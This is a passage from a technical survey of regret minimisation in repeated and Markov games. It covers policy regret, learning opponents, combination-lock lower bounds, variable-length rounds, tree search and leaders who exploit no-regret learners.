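The external regret bound gives B − A ≤ τR(J), because each block's payoff is an average over τ rounds. The totals B and C differ only in the first m rounds of each block. After that, the opponent remembers nothing but a in both cases. Each of those rounds contributes at most one point, so C − B ≤ mJ. Therefore

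policy regret ≤ τ R(T/τ) + mT/τ.

An incomplete last block adds at most τ. When R(J) is c√J, the first term is c√(τT). Longer blocks increase this term and reduce the other. With τ of order T^(1/3), both terms are of order T^(2/3), so average policy regret tends to zero.

For two actions, a million rounds and an opponent with memory 1, Exp3 with blocks of 100 rounds has policy regret of at most about 26,700 points, or 0.027 per round. Without blocks, its external regret is at most 1,665 points.

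The agent doesn't need to know m. If it knows m, it can leave the first m rounds of each block out of the average and choose a better block length. The bound then grows with the cube root of m instead of in proportion to m.

Arora and colleagues left open whether a better rate was possible. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) reports that Ofer Dekel and co-authors proved in 2014 that no better rate is possible for agents who see only their own payoffs. An opponent can force regret of order T^(2/3) just by reducing the payoff whenever the agent switches actions.

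### Opponents who settle down during a trial

An opponent can remember the whole game and still be easy to learn about, if old events gradually stop mattering. This is the idea behind de Farias and Megiddo, in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*. The agent has a finite list of candidate strategies, called experts, which may be constant actions or more complicated rules. An opponent is flexible if each expert e has a value μ_e such that, after any history, following e for s rounds gives an average payoff whose expected distance from μ_e is at most

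c / s^r,

for some constants c and r > 1/4.

Against an open-ended partner, each constant action has a fixed long-run value. Flexibility also limits how many rounds the average payoff takes to get close to that value. Tit-for-tat is flexible because, whatever happened before, s rounds of cooperation give an average payoff within 0.6/s of 0.6, and s rounds of defection give one within 0.8/s of 0.2. Many opponents that a finite automaton can describe are also flexible, as long as they cannot get stuck in different modes of behaviour depending on the past.

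De Farias and Megiddo's strategic experts algorithm works in phases:

1. In phase i, the agent explores with probability 1/i by choosing an expert at random. Otherwise, it chooses the expert with the highest recorded average.
2. If this is the kth time the agent has chosen that expert, it follows the expert for k rounds.
3. It updates the expert's average, using only the payoffs it earned while following that expert.

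The lengthening phases give the opponent time to react. Against tit-for-tat, once the agent has used each constant action in ten phases, the recorded average for cooperation is at least 0.49 and the average for defection is at most 0.35. Exploration becomes rare but never stops, with about seven exploration phases expected among the first 1,000.

Against a flexible opponent, the agent's long-run average is at least the highest μ_e, with probability one. A weaker guarantee holds against any opponent. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the best expert did during its own phases, measured by the lower limit of each expert's recorded average. An agent can therefore secure the minmax value by including an expert that secures it, such as one that flips a fair coin in matching pennies.

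The theorem gives no rate. A later paper by de Farias and Megiddo, *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*, shows that exploring with probability 1/i can be extremely slow. The number of phases its bound requires grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. If the agent instead explores with probability i^(−α), for some α between 0 and 1, the number grows only polynomially. Exploring at a constant rate lets the agent notice if the opponent changes, but some error remains forever.

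The later paper also assumes only a lower bound on each expert's payoff after any history. This extends the theorem to the grim-trigger game, but the guarantee there is modest. After the worst history, each action yields 1 per round, so the algorithm is guaranteed an average of 1, while an agent who knew the partner's strategy would get 2.

Fictitious play is not flexible. Flexibility requires the limit c/s^r to hold after every history, but a fair trial takes longer as the history grows, as in the earlier example with Alice and Bob.

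This failure can halve a player's payoff. Suppose two partners each earn 0.5 per round if both choose their first action, 1 if both choose their second, and 0 otherwise. Bob uses fictitious play. Alice uses the strategic experts algorithm, which has followed her first action for 1,000 phases, or 500,500 rounds. Bob will switch only after she has played her second action about 250,000 times, but her exploration phases for that action last only a few rounds. She will probably keep earning 0.5 per round when she could earn 1.

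According to Loftin and Oliehoek, a later algorithm by Jan Poland and Marcus Hutter allows the necessary trial length to grow with the history, but more slowly than the fourth root of the number of rounds played, which is only 10 after 10,000 rounds.

### Opponents who are also learning

Most real opponents try to earn a high payoff rather than maximize someone else's regret. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues argue that this self-interest removes much of the conflict between external and policy regret.

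The paper first tries to show, with an example, how severe the conflict between the two kinds of regret can be in general. If the last two actions were the same, repeating that action pays 1/2 and switching pays 1. If they differed, every action pays 0. The paper claims that low regret of either kind then forces high regret of the other, which is not quite right. An agent that repeatedly plays A, A, B, B earns 1 and 0 in turn, so it averages 1/2, the same as always playing one action. With the payoffs held fixed, no constant action would have averaged more than 3/8, so this agent has neither kind of regret. The example works if switching pays 0.9 instead of 1, and tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma proves the same point.

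The conflict disappears, in a limited sense, if both players use stable learning algorithms. An algorithm is stable if changing the last m actions it has seen barely changes its probabilities. For exponential weights and Exp3, these changes add up to at most order m√T over T rounds. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues prove that

policy regret ≤ external regret + a constant × the total change in the opponent's probabilities,

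so for fixed m, policy regret is also of order √T.

For example, suppose both players have two actions and use exponential weights with the best learning rate for 10,000 rounds. Changing one of the agent's past actions moves the opponent's probabilities by at most 1.2 percentage points. So the agent's policy regret with m = 1 is at most about 59 + 118 = 177, or 0.018 per round.

However, the benchmark here replaces only the agent's last m actions before each round and keeps the rest of its history. It doesn't ask how a learning opponent would have behaved if the agent had acted differently from the start. The difference matters in the stag hunt, for which Liu and colleagues use these payoffs for each player:

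| Player's own action | Other player hunts stag | Other player hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Hare | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Hunting stag is the better reply only if the other player does so with probability above 2/3. Two players who use exponential weights start by hunting stag with probability 1/2, so they almost certainly drift towards hare and earn about 0.5 per round. If one of them had always hunted stag, the other would have learned to do the same, and both would have earned nearly 1. The theorem still holds, because changing a few recent actions would hardly have affected the other player's behaviour. But the agent earns almost half a point less per round than it would have by always hunting stag.

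Arora, Dinitz and colleagues also show that when both players have low policy regret in their sense, play approaches a set of "policy equilibria". In a policy equilibrium, neither player would gain by switching to a constant action, taking into account how the other would react. Every coarse correlated equilibrium corresponds to a policy equilibrium, but some policy equilibria allow play that is not a coarse correlated equilibrium.

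### Opponents whose memory fades

Stable learners hardly react to recent events, whereas people in repeated games often react to what just happened and forget what happened long ago. Liu and colleagues study opponents with fading memories, using repeated policy regret. Let π = (π₁, …, π_T) be the agent's strategies in successive rounds and φ the opponents' strategies, all of which may depend on the history. Let V_T(π, φ) be the agent's expected total payoff. Then

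repeated policy regret = max over alternatives π′ of V_T(π′, φ) − V_T(π, φ).

The opponents' rules stay the same in both terms, but under π′ they respond to a different history.

Liu and colleagues prove that this regret can grow in proportion to T unless three conditions hold:

- The alternative strategy changes slowly, so that its total change grows more slowly than T. Otherwise, in matching pennies, it could name the right side in every round.
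- The alternative cannot remember everything, since even a strategy that never changes could otherwise count the rounds.
- The opponents cannot remember everything, since they could then punish the agent's first action forever.

Limiting how many rounds an opponent looks back is not enough to restore a guarantee, because the opponent's own actions can carry information forward. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player might cooperate only if both players cooperated in the previous round. If the agent defects once, this player defects in the next round, then responds to its own defection by defecting again, and so on forever. The block method requires payoffs to depend only on the agent's last m actions, so it does not cover this opponent.

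Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the influence of the past decays. If two histories agree in their last k rounds, the probabilities that a player gives to any action after them may differ by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − γ^(k+1)),

where γ is a constant below 1. Random variation in behaviour prevents old information from surviving. Suppose a player repeats its own last action but chooses afresh at random with probability 1 per cent in each round. The chance that its action still reflects the original choice is 37 per cent after 100 rounds and 0.7 per cent after 500.

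This assumption is much stronger than the necessary conditions. It excludes strict tit-for-tat, which always cooperates after some histories and never cooperates after others. To approximate the regret by ignoring the distant past, Liu and colleagues require γ to be at most 1/8 for two players. At that value, an opponent who tends to copy the agent's last move could do so only 53 per cent of the time.

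Minimizing the regret is also computationally hard. A payoff late in the game depends on products of probabilities from many earlier rounds, so improving each round's strategy separately may not produce the best overall strategy. Liu and colleagues offer three methods for this problem.

If the agent has an **optimization oracle**, a procedure that solves these difficult optimization problems, its average regret vanishes when the alternative changes slowly and everyone's memory fades. But there may be no efficient procedure for solving them.

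**Local regret.** The agent considers changing its strategy in one round at a time and adds up the possible gains. Each gain is linear in that round's strategy, so small steps in the direction of improvement work. For two players with two actions each, an agent that looks back m rounds has average local regret of roughly at most

4^(m+1) √(P/T) + (5γ)^(m+1),

where P limits the alternative's total change. With γ = 1/8, bringing the second term below 0.01 takes m = 9, and the first term then contains a factor of about a million. Even with P = 1, and ignoring constants, the first term falls below 0.01 only after about 10^16 rounds.

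If the opponents also change their strategies slowly, the agent can treat the last M rounds as the state of a Markov game, which is a Markov decision process with several players. It then optimizes how often each state and action occur together, because the average payoff is linear in these frequencies. Average repeated policy regret is at most ε after on the order of Δ/ε⁴ rounds, where Δ is the total change in the strategies of the opponents and the alternative. Instead of the decay condition, this method requires a fixed memory length and a minimum probability for every action, so it allows an opponent who plays tit-for-tat with occasional mistakes.

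Liu and colleagues tested the local method in the stag hunt. Both players used it for 100,000 iterations with a learning rate of 0.01, starting from random strategies and looking back one, two or three rounds. Over 10,000 runs, the method more often led to the equilibrium in which both hunt stag and each receives 1 instead of 0.5. They attribute this to the wider range of equilibria in repeated games. They do not prove that the method selects the better equilibrium, and the experiment does not test it against players using other methods.

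### A fixed response to the agent's policy

A faster rate is possible if the opponent's rule for responding never changes. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, Arora (2026) studies episodic games in which the agent sees only partial signals of the underlying state. In each episode, the opponent's behaviour follows a fixed rule based on the agent's last m policies. Arora also assumes that similar policies provoke similar responses, and that a short series of signals reveals enough about the state.

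The agent keeps a set of models that fit the data so far, picks the most optimistic one and follows its best policy for an epoch of many episodes. The maximum length doubles from one epoch to the next, and an epoch ends early if the data contradict the model. Over T episodes, policy regret is of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the size of the problem. Arora proves that no algorithm can improve on this growth rate, even against an opponent with no memory.

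The improvement over T^(2/3) comes from changing policy less often. With each change, the agent loses up to m episodes while the opponent adjusts. The block method allows about T^(2/3) changes, because payoffs may vary arbitrarily over time and the agent has to keep checking its choice. When the opponent's response rule is fixed, the total loss from adjustment grows only like m ln T. Arora extends the result to opponents with unlimited memory, provided the influence of old policies fades geometrically.

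### A prior that contains the opponent

A Bayesian agent can try to learn the opponent's whole strategy, however much of the past play that strategy depends on. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied this approach in 1993 under the name rational learning. Each player starts with a prior over the other's strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule and plays a best reply to the resulting beliefs, taking into account how the other will react in later rounds.

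Learning is easy if the agent's prior gives the opponent's true strategy a positive weight w. The agent then assigns every possible history at least w times its true probability, so the total expected error of its predictions over the entire game, measured by relative entropy, is at most ln(1/w). If w = 1/1,000, the bound is about 6.9. The agent's forecast of the next action is then off by more than 10 percentage points in at most 345 rounds on average, however long the game lasts.

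Kalai and Lehrer proved that if all players discount future payoffs and have priors that meet a condition of this kind, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Policy regret may still be large, because the agent learns to predict only what happens along the path it takes. In the grim-trigger game, Alice may assign probability 1/2 to each of Bob's two strategies and choose the wrong first action. She then predicts b₃ perfectly in every later round and earns 1 instead of 2.

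When both players learn, the condition on priors also runs into the circularity that Loftin and Oliehoek describe. John Nachbar showed in 1997, and more generally in 2005, that careful choice of priors cannot always solve this problem. In a large class of repeated games, no beliefs satisfy all three of these requirements:

- Each player learns to predict the other whenever both use strategies that the other considers possible.
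- The strategies that each player considers possible form a rich set, which includes simple responses to the strategies under consideration.
- Each player's best reply to their own beliefs is among the strategies that the other considers possible.

Matching pennies shows why. Alice wants the pennies to match and Bob wants them to differ. Suppose Alice's beliefs lead her to a deterministic strategy s, which Bob considers possible. A simple response for Bob is to work out what s will do and choose the other side. If the set of strategies Alice considers possible for Bob is rich, it includes this response, so she learns to predict it. Since s is a best reply to her beliefs, it should match Bob almost every time. But Bob's response ensures that s never matches. Further conditions extend the result to players who randomize.

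Beliefs can satisfy the first and third requirements if they are narrow enough. If Alice and Bob are each certain that the other will toss a fair coin in every round, tossing a coin is a best reply for both, and if both do so, their beliefs are correct. But an agent with this belief could keep tossing a coin even if the opponent showed heads every time, which is the failure Hannan consistency rules out.

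## Do the guarantees survive in games with many states or stages?

Most of the results so far concern a one-round game that repeats. In many games, each move also changes the position from which the players move next. If such a game has a fixed length, vanishing regret remains possible in principle, but the number of repetitions an agent needs can grow exponentially with the game's length. If the agent's actions affect how long each round lasts, the natural version of Hannan consistency can be impossible to achieve, however long play continues.

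### Markov games

In each state of a Markov game, the players choose actions simultaneously, and these actions and the current state determine the probabilities of the next state. Suppose an agent and an opponent play K episodes of H steps, with a payoff between 0 and 1 at every step. A Markov policy's action probabilities depend only on the current state and the step number, while a general policy's can depend on everything that has happened in the episode.

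Let V(μ, ν) be the agent's expected total payoff in an episode when it follows policy μ and the opponent follows ν. If they use μ_k and ν_k in episode k, the agent's regret against the best fixed policy is

R_K = max over μ of [ V(μ, ν_1) + … + V(μ, ν_K) ] − [ V(μ_1, ν_1) + … + V(μ_K, ν_K) ].

With one state and one step, this is external regret in expected payoffs. With more steps, the comparison accounts for the opponent's reactions to μ within an episode, because ν_k can respond to the states μ leads to, but it doesn't account for reactions from one episode to the next.

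If a learner treats each deterministic Markov policy as one action, its average regret per episode relative to Markov policies goes to zero, as in a single-agent decision process, but slowly. With two states and two actions at each of 20 steps, Exp3's bound on this regret takes about 6 × 10^17 episodes to fall to 1 per cent of the maximum payoff.

### A lock with 20 choices

*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth if the agent sees only the states and its own payoffs. The proof uses a "combination lock". A simplified version works as follows.

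At each of 20 steps, the agent is in a left or a right room and chooses one of two doors. A secret code of 20 binary digits, the same in every episode, determines the correct door for each room at each step. The agent starts on a winning path, and one wrong door puts it on a losing path for the rest of the episode. At the end it receives 1 if it is still on the winning path and 0 otherwise.

The opponent controls the moves between rooms. In every episode, it tosses a coin for each step to decide which room is on the winning path and which is on the losing path. The agent sees a random sequence of rooms whether or not it has made a mistake, so only the final payoff is informative.

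Each episode therefore tests one of 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible codes. If the code is random, an agent that never repeats a failed guess needs about 524,000 episodes on average to find it. After 100,000 episodes, its chance of having found the code is less than 10 per cent. A fixed Markov policy that used the right code would have won all 100,000 episodes.

In the original construction the final payoff is also random, so one trial of a code is not enough. Tian and colleagues prove that regret is at least of order

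min{ √(2^H K), K }.

It therefore grows in proportion to K until the number of episodes is of order 2^H.

This lock would be easy to open if the agent could see the opponent's actions. Two of the opponent's four actions at each step make the next room depend on the agent's door, and the opponent uses these two only on the winning path. An agent that saw the actions would notice its first mistake immediately and learn at least one new digit from every failed episode, so it would open the lock by the 21st episode.

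However, *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) shows that seeing the opponent's actions does not help in general. In one construction, the opponent's action specifies the next state, which the agent observes anyway, so seeing the action adds no information. The opponent uses its memory of the whole episode to imitate a process with a hidden state. Regret is then at least of order min{K, 2^H}, even though the opponent follows the same general policy in every episode. If the opponent instead picks one of H Markov policies at random for each episode, the lower bound is still of order min{K, 2^H}/H.

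Computation is a separate obstacle. According to Tian and colleagues, Yu Bai, Chi Jin and Tiancheng Yu proved in 2020 that achieving vanishing regret against the best fixed policy is computationally hard, even when the agent sees the opponent's actions. Liu, Wang and Jin prove a stronger result, for a setting where the agent knows the rules of the game, the opponent draws its policy at random from a small known set of Markov policies, and the agent learns after each episode which policy was drawn. Let K be the number of episodes and c any positive constant. No efficient algorithm can keep regret below K^(1−c) times a polynomial in the size of the game, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomized algorithm, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof shows that finding the best Markov policy against a known mixture of opponents is itself computationally hard.

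These results depend on how much the opponent can influence the state. When only the payoffs change arbitrarily and the agent alone affects the state, algorithms such as Yu, Mannor and Shimkin's can achieve vanishing regret.

### When the opponent reveals its policy

If computing time is no object, learning becomes feasible when the opponent reveals its full policy after each episode. The agent can then estimate what any other policy would have earned in that episode. Liu, Wang and Jin apply exponential weights to these estimates, with a bonus for parts of the game that the agent has rarely visited. For S states and A combinations of the players' actions, regret against the best Markov policy is of order

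H² S √(AK),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the number of episodes needed for a given average regret by about 16. In the lock, going from 20 to 40 choices raises the number of codes from about a million to 1.1 trillion.

The benchmark must not include too many policies. Suppose there is only one state, each player has two actions, and the agent earns 1 if the players' actions match in the last of 20 steps. In every episode, the opponent chooses its 20 actions by tossing a fair coin, so no agent can expect to win more than half the episodes. But over 1,000 episodes, few if any will share the same first 19 opponent actions. A general policy, which can depend on those actions, could therefore be chosen in hindsight to match the opponent's last action in nearly every episode. This is the same problem as giving every round its own category.

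Liu, Wang and Jin show that an agent can compete with all general policies if the opponent uses only a small number of different policies. The agent doesn't need to know these policies in advance. It adds each new one to a list and considers only best replies to mixtures of the policies on the list.

### Earning the minimax value

When the opponent reveals nothing, the agent can still aim for the minimax value, which is the expected payoff per episode that it could guarantee if it knew the rules of the game. This goal can be easy to meet. In the lock, the opponent could have made every code fail, so the minimax value is 0 and an agent that never finds the code has no regret.

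Tian and colleagues gave the first algorithm with vanishing regret against this value for agents that cannot see the opponent's actions. The agent runs a separate policy similar to Exp3 for every state and step. It feeds each policy the immediate payoff plus an estimate of what the next state is worth. Regret grows like K^(2/3), and the bound doesn't depend on how many actions the opponent has. This is especially useful with several opponents, since ten opponents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions.

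*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Ratliff et al., 2026) introduced a stricter benchmark, the empirical Nash value. This is the value the agent could guarantee if the opponent, in each state, had to use one of the action distributions it used there in some episode. If the opponent never changes its policy, the benchmark equals the payoff of a best reply. In matching pennies, for example, it is 0.6 if the opponent shows heads with probability 60 per cent in every episode. But if the opponent always shows heads in 99 per cent of episodes and always shows tails in the rest, the benchmark is only 1/2, whereas Hannan's would be 0.99.

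The algorithm has regret of order √K against a fixed opponent and K^(2/3) in the worst case. If the opponent changes its policy L times, regret is at most of order √(LK), and the algorithm does not need L as an input.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, explain why this approach has difficulty improving on K^(2/3). Suppose a state in the second step has a payoff of 1 in the first 990,000 of a million episodes and 0 in the last 10,000. Its average past payoff never falls below 0.99, so over the last 10,000 episodes the agent credits earlier actions with at least 9,900 points that it never receives.

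Using only the most recent W episodes shortens this delay but makes the estimates noisier. The loss is about W points from the delay and about K/√W from the noise. These are equal at W = K^(2/3), so the total loss is then of order K^(2/3).

Their new algorithm avoids this trade-off and achieves regret of order √K against any opponent. It considers many possible tables of what each state is worth, learns separate action probabilities for each table, and gives more weight to tables whose predictions are consistent with later payoffs. It then mixes the corresponding policies differently in each state, to keep the estimates in line with what the agent actually earns. The bound is

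H^(3/2) S √(AK),

ignoring logarithmic factors, where S now counts the states at all steps and A counts only the agent's actions. The growth with K is the best possible. However, with two states at each of 20 steps and a million episodes, the algorithm might have to keep track of about 10^292 tables. Liu, Luo and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve the same rate.

They also report a 2025 result with regret of order √K against an opponent who sees the agent's action before replying. The regret is measured against the lower value of a game in which the opponent always moves second. That value would be 0 in matching pennies.

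*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) describes vanishing external regret, in its introduction, as well established for agents that see the opponent's actions. This is misleading, because the known guarantees are for regret against the minimax value, while the lower bounds of Liu, Wang and Jin apply to regret against the best fixed policy. For policy regret, the paper obtains a √T rate by restricting how the opponent can respond.

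### Rounds of different lengths

In an episode of fixed length, the agent's choices do not affect how much time it has left for later episodes. An online chess player who wants to win as many points per hour as possible faces a different problem, since some styles of play lead to longer games. Mannor and Shimkin (2007) study such problems in *Regret Minimization in Repeated Matrix Games with Variable Stage Duration*. Let d(a, y) be the length of a round with action a and outcome y. The natural benchmark is the highest payoff per hour that a constant action would have earned:

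max over a of [ u(a, y_1) + … + u(a, y_T) ] / [ d(a, y_1) + … + d(a, y_T) ].

If the length of a round depends only on the outcome, every action would have taken the same total time, and any Hannan-consistent policy reaches the benchmark. If the length depends on the agent's action, there may be no such policy. Mannor and Shimkin prove this with the following game, in which payoffs go up to 5:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
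|---|---|---|
| Quick action (1 hour) | 0 | 5 |
| Slow action (3 hours) | 1 | 0 |

Suppose outcome 1 occurs in the first 1,000 rounds and outcome 2 in the next 1,000. Over the first half, the best constant action is the slow one, which earns 1/3 of a point per hour. To match it, the agent must choose the slow action almost every time, which takes about 3,000 hours and earns about 1,000 points. It can then earn 5,000 points in the next 1,000 hours, for an average of 6,000/4,000 = 1.5 points per hour. But always choosing the quick action would have earned 5,000 points in 2,000 hours, or 2.5 per hour.

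The agent could instead choose the quick action from the start, but then it would have earned nothing by the halfway point. The best compromise is to use the quick action in about 87 per cent of the first 1,000 rounds, which leaves a regret of about 0.23 points per hour at both times. By repeating this pattern in ever longer blocks, the opponent can keep the regret from vanishing.

Even an agent that knows the whole sequence in advance cannot avoid regret at both times, so the obstacle is not learning. Choosing the better action in every round would leave no regret in an ordinary repeated game, but here it gives the average of 1.5. The slow action is better in the first half, but it adds low-paid hours that keep lowering the average later.

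Mannor and Shimkin point out that when the lengths are whole numbers, such a game is a special case of a Markov game with no fixed end. The impossibility result therefore extends to these Markov games, even if play always returns to the same state.

Two replacements for the benchmark have been proposed. The first uses Blackwell's approachability method, which works for convex targets. The target here is described by the payoff per hour and the number of times each outcome occurs per hour, and it may not be convex. Enlarging it until it is convex gives a lower benchmark that the agent can always reach.

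The second is calibrated play, in which the agent makes calibrated forecasts of the outcome probabilities and chooses the action with the highest ratio of expected payoff to expected length. Its guarantee is always at least as high as the first one's and sometimes higher. In the example, if both outcomes have occurred equally often, calibrated play guarantees about 1.37 points per hour. This is well below the original benchmark of 2.5 but far above the minmax value of about 0.31.

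Both methods guarantee more than the minmax value whenever the best constant action would have earned more than that. Calibrated play also earns the full best-reply payoff when outcomes are independent draws from a fixed distribution, which the first method may fail to do. However, calibrated forecasts usually require a lot of computation.

### Tree search with simultaneous moves

Hannan-consistent policies can also be used in programs that search for good strategies. Monte Carlo tree search, for example, can be applied to two-player zero-sum games in which the players move simultaneously at each stage, then see both moves, and receive payoffs only at the end. The possible positions are the nodes of a tree. The search simulates the game many times, with a separate bandit policy choosing each player's action at each node. After each simulation, it passes the final payoff back to all the nodes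 visited.

If the game has only one node, two Hannan-consistent policies lead average play to a Nash equilibrium. Vojtěch Kovařík and Viliam Lisý prove in *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search* that this can fail in a game with just two nodes. In their example, player 1 can stop at the first node and receive 0 or continue to a game of matching pennies. Player 1 should always continue, which is worth 1/2.

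Now suppose that player 1 alternately wins and loses each time the players reach matching pennies, with both players using heads and tails equally often. At the first node, player 1 repeats a cycle of four choices:

| Simulation | Player 1's choice | Payoff | What continuing would have paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Continue | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Stop | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Stop | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Continue | 0 | 0 |

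Player 1 averages only 1/4 but has no regret at either node. The policies at the second node do nothing in simulations that don't reach it. After player 1 wins there, the next visit is a loss, whether it comes in simulation 2, 3 or 4. The regret calculation therefore counts this loss three times and the win only once, so always continuing appears to be worth 1/4. But if player 1 had continued every time, the average payoff would have been 1/2. External regret again doesn't account for how the environment would have reacted to the alternative.

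Policies that blindly follow this script are not Hannan-consistent. Kovařík and Lisý make them Hannan-consistent by adding occasional random checks and, as in the game with the fee, a switch to a standard policy if the other player departs from the script. When both players use these modified policies, average play settles at a point where one of them could gain more than 1/5 by changing strategy.

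They offer two ways to restore convergence. One is for each node to pass the average of all the payoffs obtained there so far to the node above it, instead of the latest payoff. In the example, this average approaches 1/2, so a Hannan-consistent policy has to continue almost every time. This works with any Hannan-consistent policy that keeps trying every combination of actions at every node. With ε-consistent policies and a tree of depth D, average play comes arbitrarily close to a strategy pair in which neither player can gain more than 2D(D + 1)ε by changing strategy. For D = 5 and ε = 0.001, that is 0.06.

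The other option is to keep the ordinary search but require **unbiased payoff observations**. At each node, the plain average of the payoffs must converge to the same value as a weighted average in which each payoff counts once for every simulation in which it was on offer. The example violates this condition because the two averages are 1/2 and 1/4. When the condition holds, ordinary search also converges, but the error bound grows exponentially with depth. For D = 5 and ε = 0.001, the bound is about 0.33.

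Kovařík and Lisý could not prove that Exp3 or regret matching meets the condition, but both algorithms appeared to meet it in their experiments. Ordinary search usually came as close to equilibrium as the averaging version and got there faster, with much smaller errors than the bounds allow. Kovařík and Lisý conjecture that convergence is guaranteed if the policies change their probabilities slowly enough, as Exp3 does, because one node's choices could not then stay synchronized with the payoffs from another.

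## Should an agent want a no-regret policy?

A policy could take its worst action for the first million rounds, switch to exponential weights, and still be Hannan-consistent. Any finite loss divided by a growing number of rounds tends to zero, so the definition permits any behaviour over a finite stretch. An agent who will face a decision only a few thousand times might reasonably ask why the property matters.

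Finite-time bounds answer much of this objection. With two actions, for example, the bound for exponential weights limits regret to 59 points over 10,000 rounds, or about 0.006 per round. The bounds are weak for very short runs, however. Over ten rounds, the same formula allows regret of 0.19 per round.

### Agents who discount the future

An agent may also care more about early rounds than late ones. Fudenberg and Levine's result on short-run payoffs, described earlier, shows that such an agent can be conditionally consistent, up to a small error, and lose at most ε of discounted payoff compared with any deterministic policy it already favours.

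The theorem would be trivial for a single known discount factor. If each round counts for 99 per cent as much as the one before, the rounds after the first thousand carry less than 0.005 per cent of the total weight, so the agent could follow the favoured policy for a thousand rounds and then switch to a consistent one. The theorem is stronger because the same policy must work for every sequence of decreasing weights that sums to 1, including those of agents so patient that the first thousand rounds hardly matter. Fudenberg and Levine describe the sacrifice of ε as insurance. The agent loses little if the favoured policy does well, and a patient agent can gain a lot if it does badly.

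The guarantee does not cover opponents who react to the agent's actions, because the theorem, like external regret, compares both policies along the same history. In the prisoner's dilemma, always defecting therefore counts as at least as good as tit-for-tat.

The theorem also requires the weights to decrease from round 1, so it does not cover an agent who reconsiders in round 10,001 and cares only about later rounds. In *Decision Making in Uncertain and Changing Environments*, Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2009) require a policy to do nearly as well as the best constant action from every date onwards, after every history. They prove that a policy fails this test, however patient the agent is, if it gives all past rounds equal weight and avoids actions with negative regret. Regret matching and fictitious play both do this.

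Their example is a weather forecaster who earns 1 for each correct forecast. Suppose the sun shines for 10,000 days and then it rains forever. Regret matching keeps forecasting sun for about another 10,000 days, until there have been as many rainy days as sunny ones. After 20,000 days the forecaster has been right 10,000 times, as often as either constant forecast, and so has no external regret. But on day 10,001, a forecaster with a discount factor of 0.999 could expect a discounted average payoff of almost 0 from staying with the policy, compared with 1 from always forecasting rain.

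As a remedy, Schlag and Zapechelnyuk apply regret matching to discounted past payoffs, so that old evidence gradually loses weight. If δ is the agent's discount factor for the future, the weight on each past payoff should shrink by a fraction of roughly ½√(1 − δ) per round. The forecaster in the example would then switch to predicting rain after about 44 days.

The guarantee is modest, though. With two constant forecasts, the expected shortfall from any date is at most about 0.22 per round when the average horizon 1/(1 − δ) is 10,000 rounds, and 0.065 when it is a million. Forgetting also reduces accuracy in stable environments. If each day is sunny with probability 2/3, always forecasting sun is right 67 per cent of the time, while a forecaster who remembers only yesterday and repeats its weather is right 56 per cent. An agent that forgets more slowly, but at a fixed rate, still sometimes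 forecasts rain after a long run of it, so its average regret stays small but does not vanish. An agent therefore has to choose between exact Hannan consistency and readiness to adapt at late dates.

If the agent knows when the last round will come, no policy can pass the test for small ε. In that round a forecaster can guarantee only 1/2, whatever happened before, while one of the two constant forecasts will earn 1.

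### Bait and switch

A different objection concerns opponents who know that the agent minimizes regret. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, study a leader who plays against such a learner. The following game, adapted from one of theirs, has payoffs between −2 and 2, with the leader's payoff first in each cell.

| | Learner plays left | Learner plays middle | Learner plays right |
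|---|---|---|---|
| Leader plays top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Leader plays bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The natural benchmark for the leader is the Stackelberg value, the most the leader can earn by publicly committing to fixed probabilities and letting the learner choose a best reply. Here it is 0. If the leader plays bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is middle, and the leader loses 2 points per round. Otherwise, no reply gives the leader more than 0 on average.

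Now suppose the leader plays top for 5,000 rounds and bottom for the next 5,000. The table shows what each of the learner's actions would have earned in total:

| After round | Left | Middle | Right | Action that a follower of past totals takes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 500 | −5,000 | 0 | left |
| 5,500 | 0 | −4,500 | 0 | right |
| 10,000 | −4,500 | 0 | 0 | (end of play) |

The learner plays left for 5,500 rounds and then right for 4,500. The leader earns 2 points in each of the last 4,500 rounds and finishes with 9,000 points, an average of 0.9 over all 10,000 rounds. The learner's total is 0, the same as it would have earned by always playing middle or always playing right, so it has no external regret.

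These numbers describe a learner who always plays the action with the best past total. Deng and colleagues prove that the same trick works against every mean-based policy. Such a policy almost never plays an action whose past total is far below the best. Exponential weights, the perturbed leader and Exp3 are all mean-based.

A learner with vanishing swap regret would avoid this. Middle would have earned 1 point per round in the 4,500 rounds when the learner in this example played right, so the learner's average swap regret is 0.45. A policy that keeps separate records for each of its actions would switch to middle soon after it started playing right.

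The general proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. If swap regret is small, each action is nearly a best reply to the leader's play in the rounds when the learner used it. So in each group the leader can earn little more than it would by committing in advance to the frequencies it played there, and its average payoff over all groups cannot exceed the Stackelberg value by much. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves the converse, that for any policy without low swap regret, there is a game in which a leader can exploit it.

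Low external regret is enough in some cases. Deng and colleagues show that in constant-sum games, no leader can beat the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. The same holds when the learner has only two actions, because low external regret then implies low swap regret.

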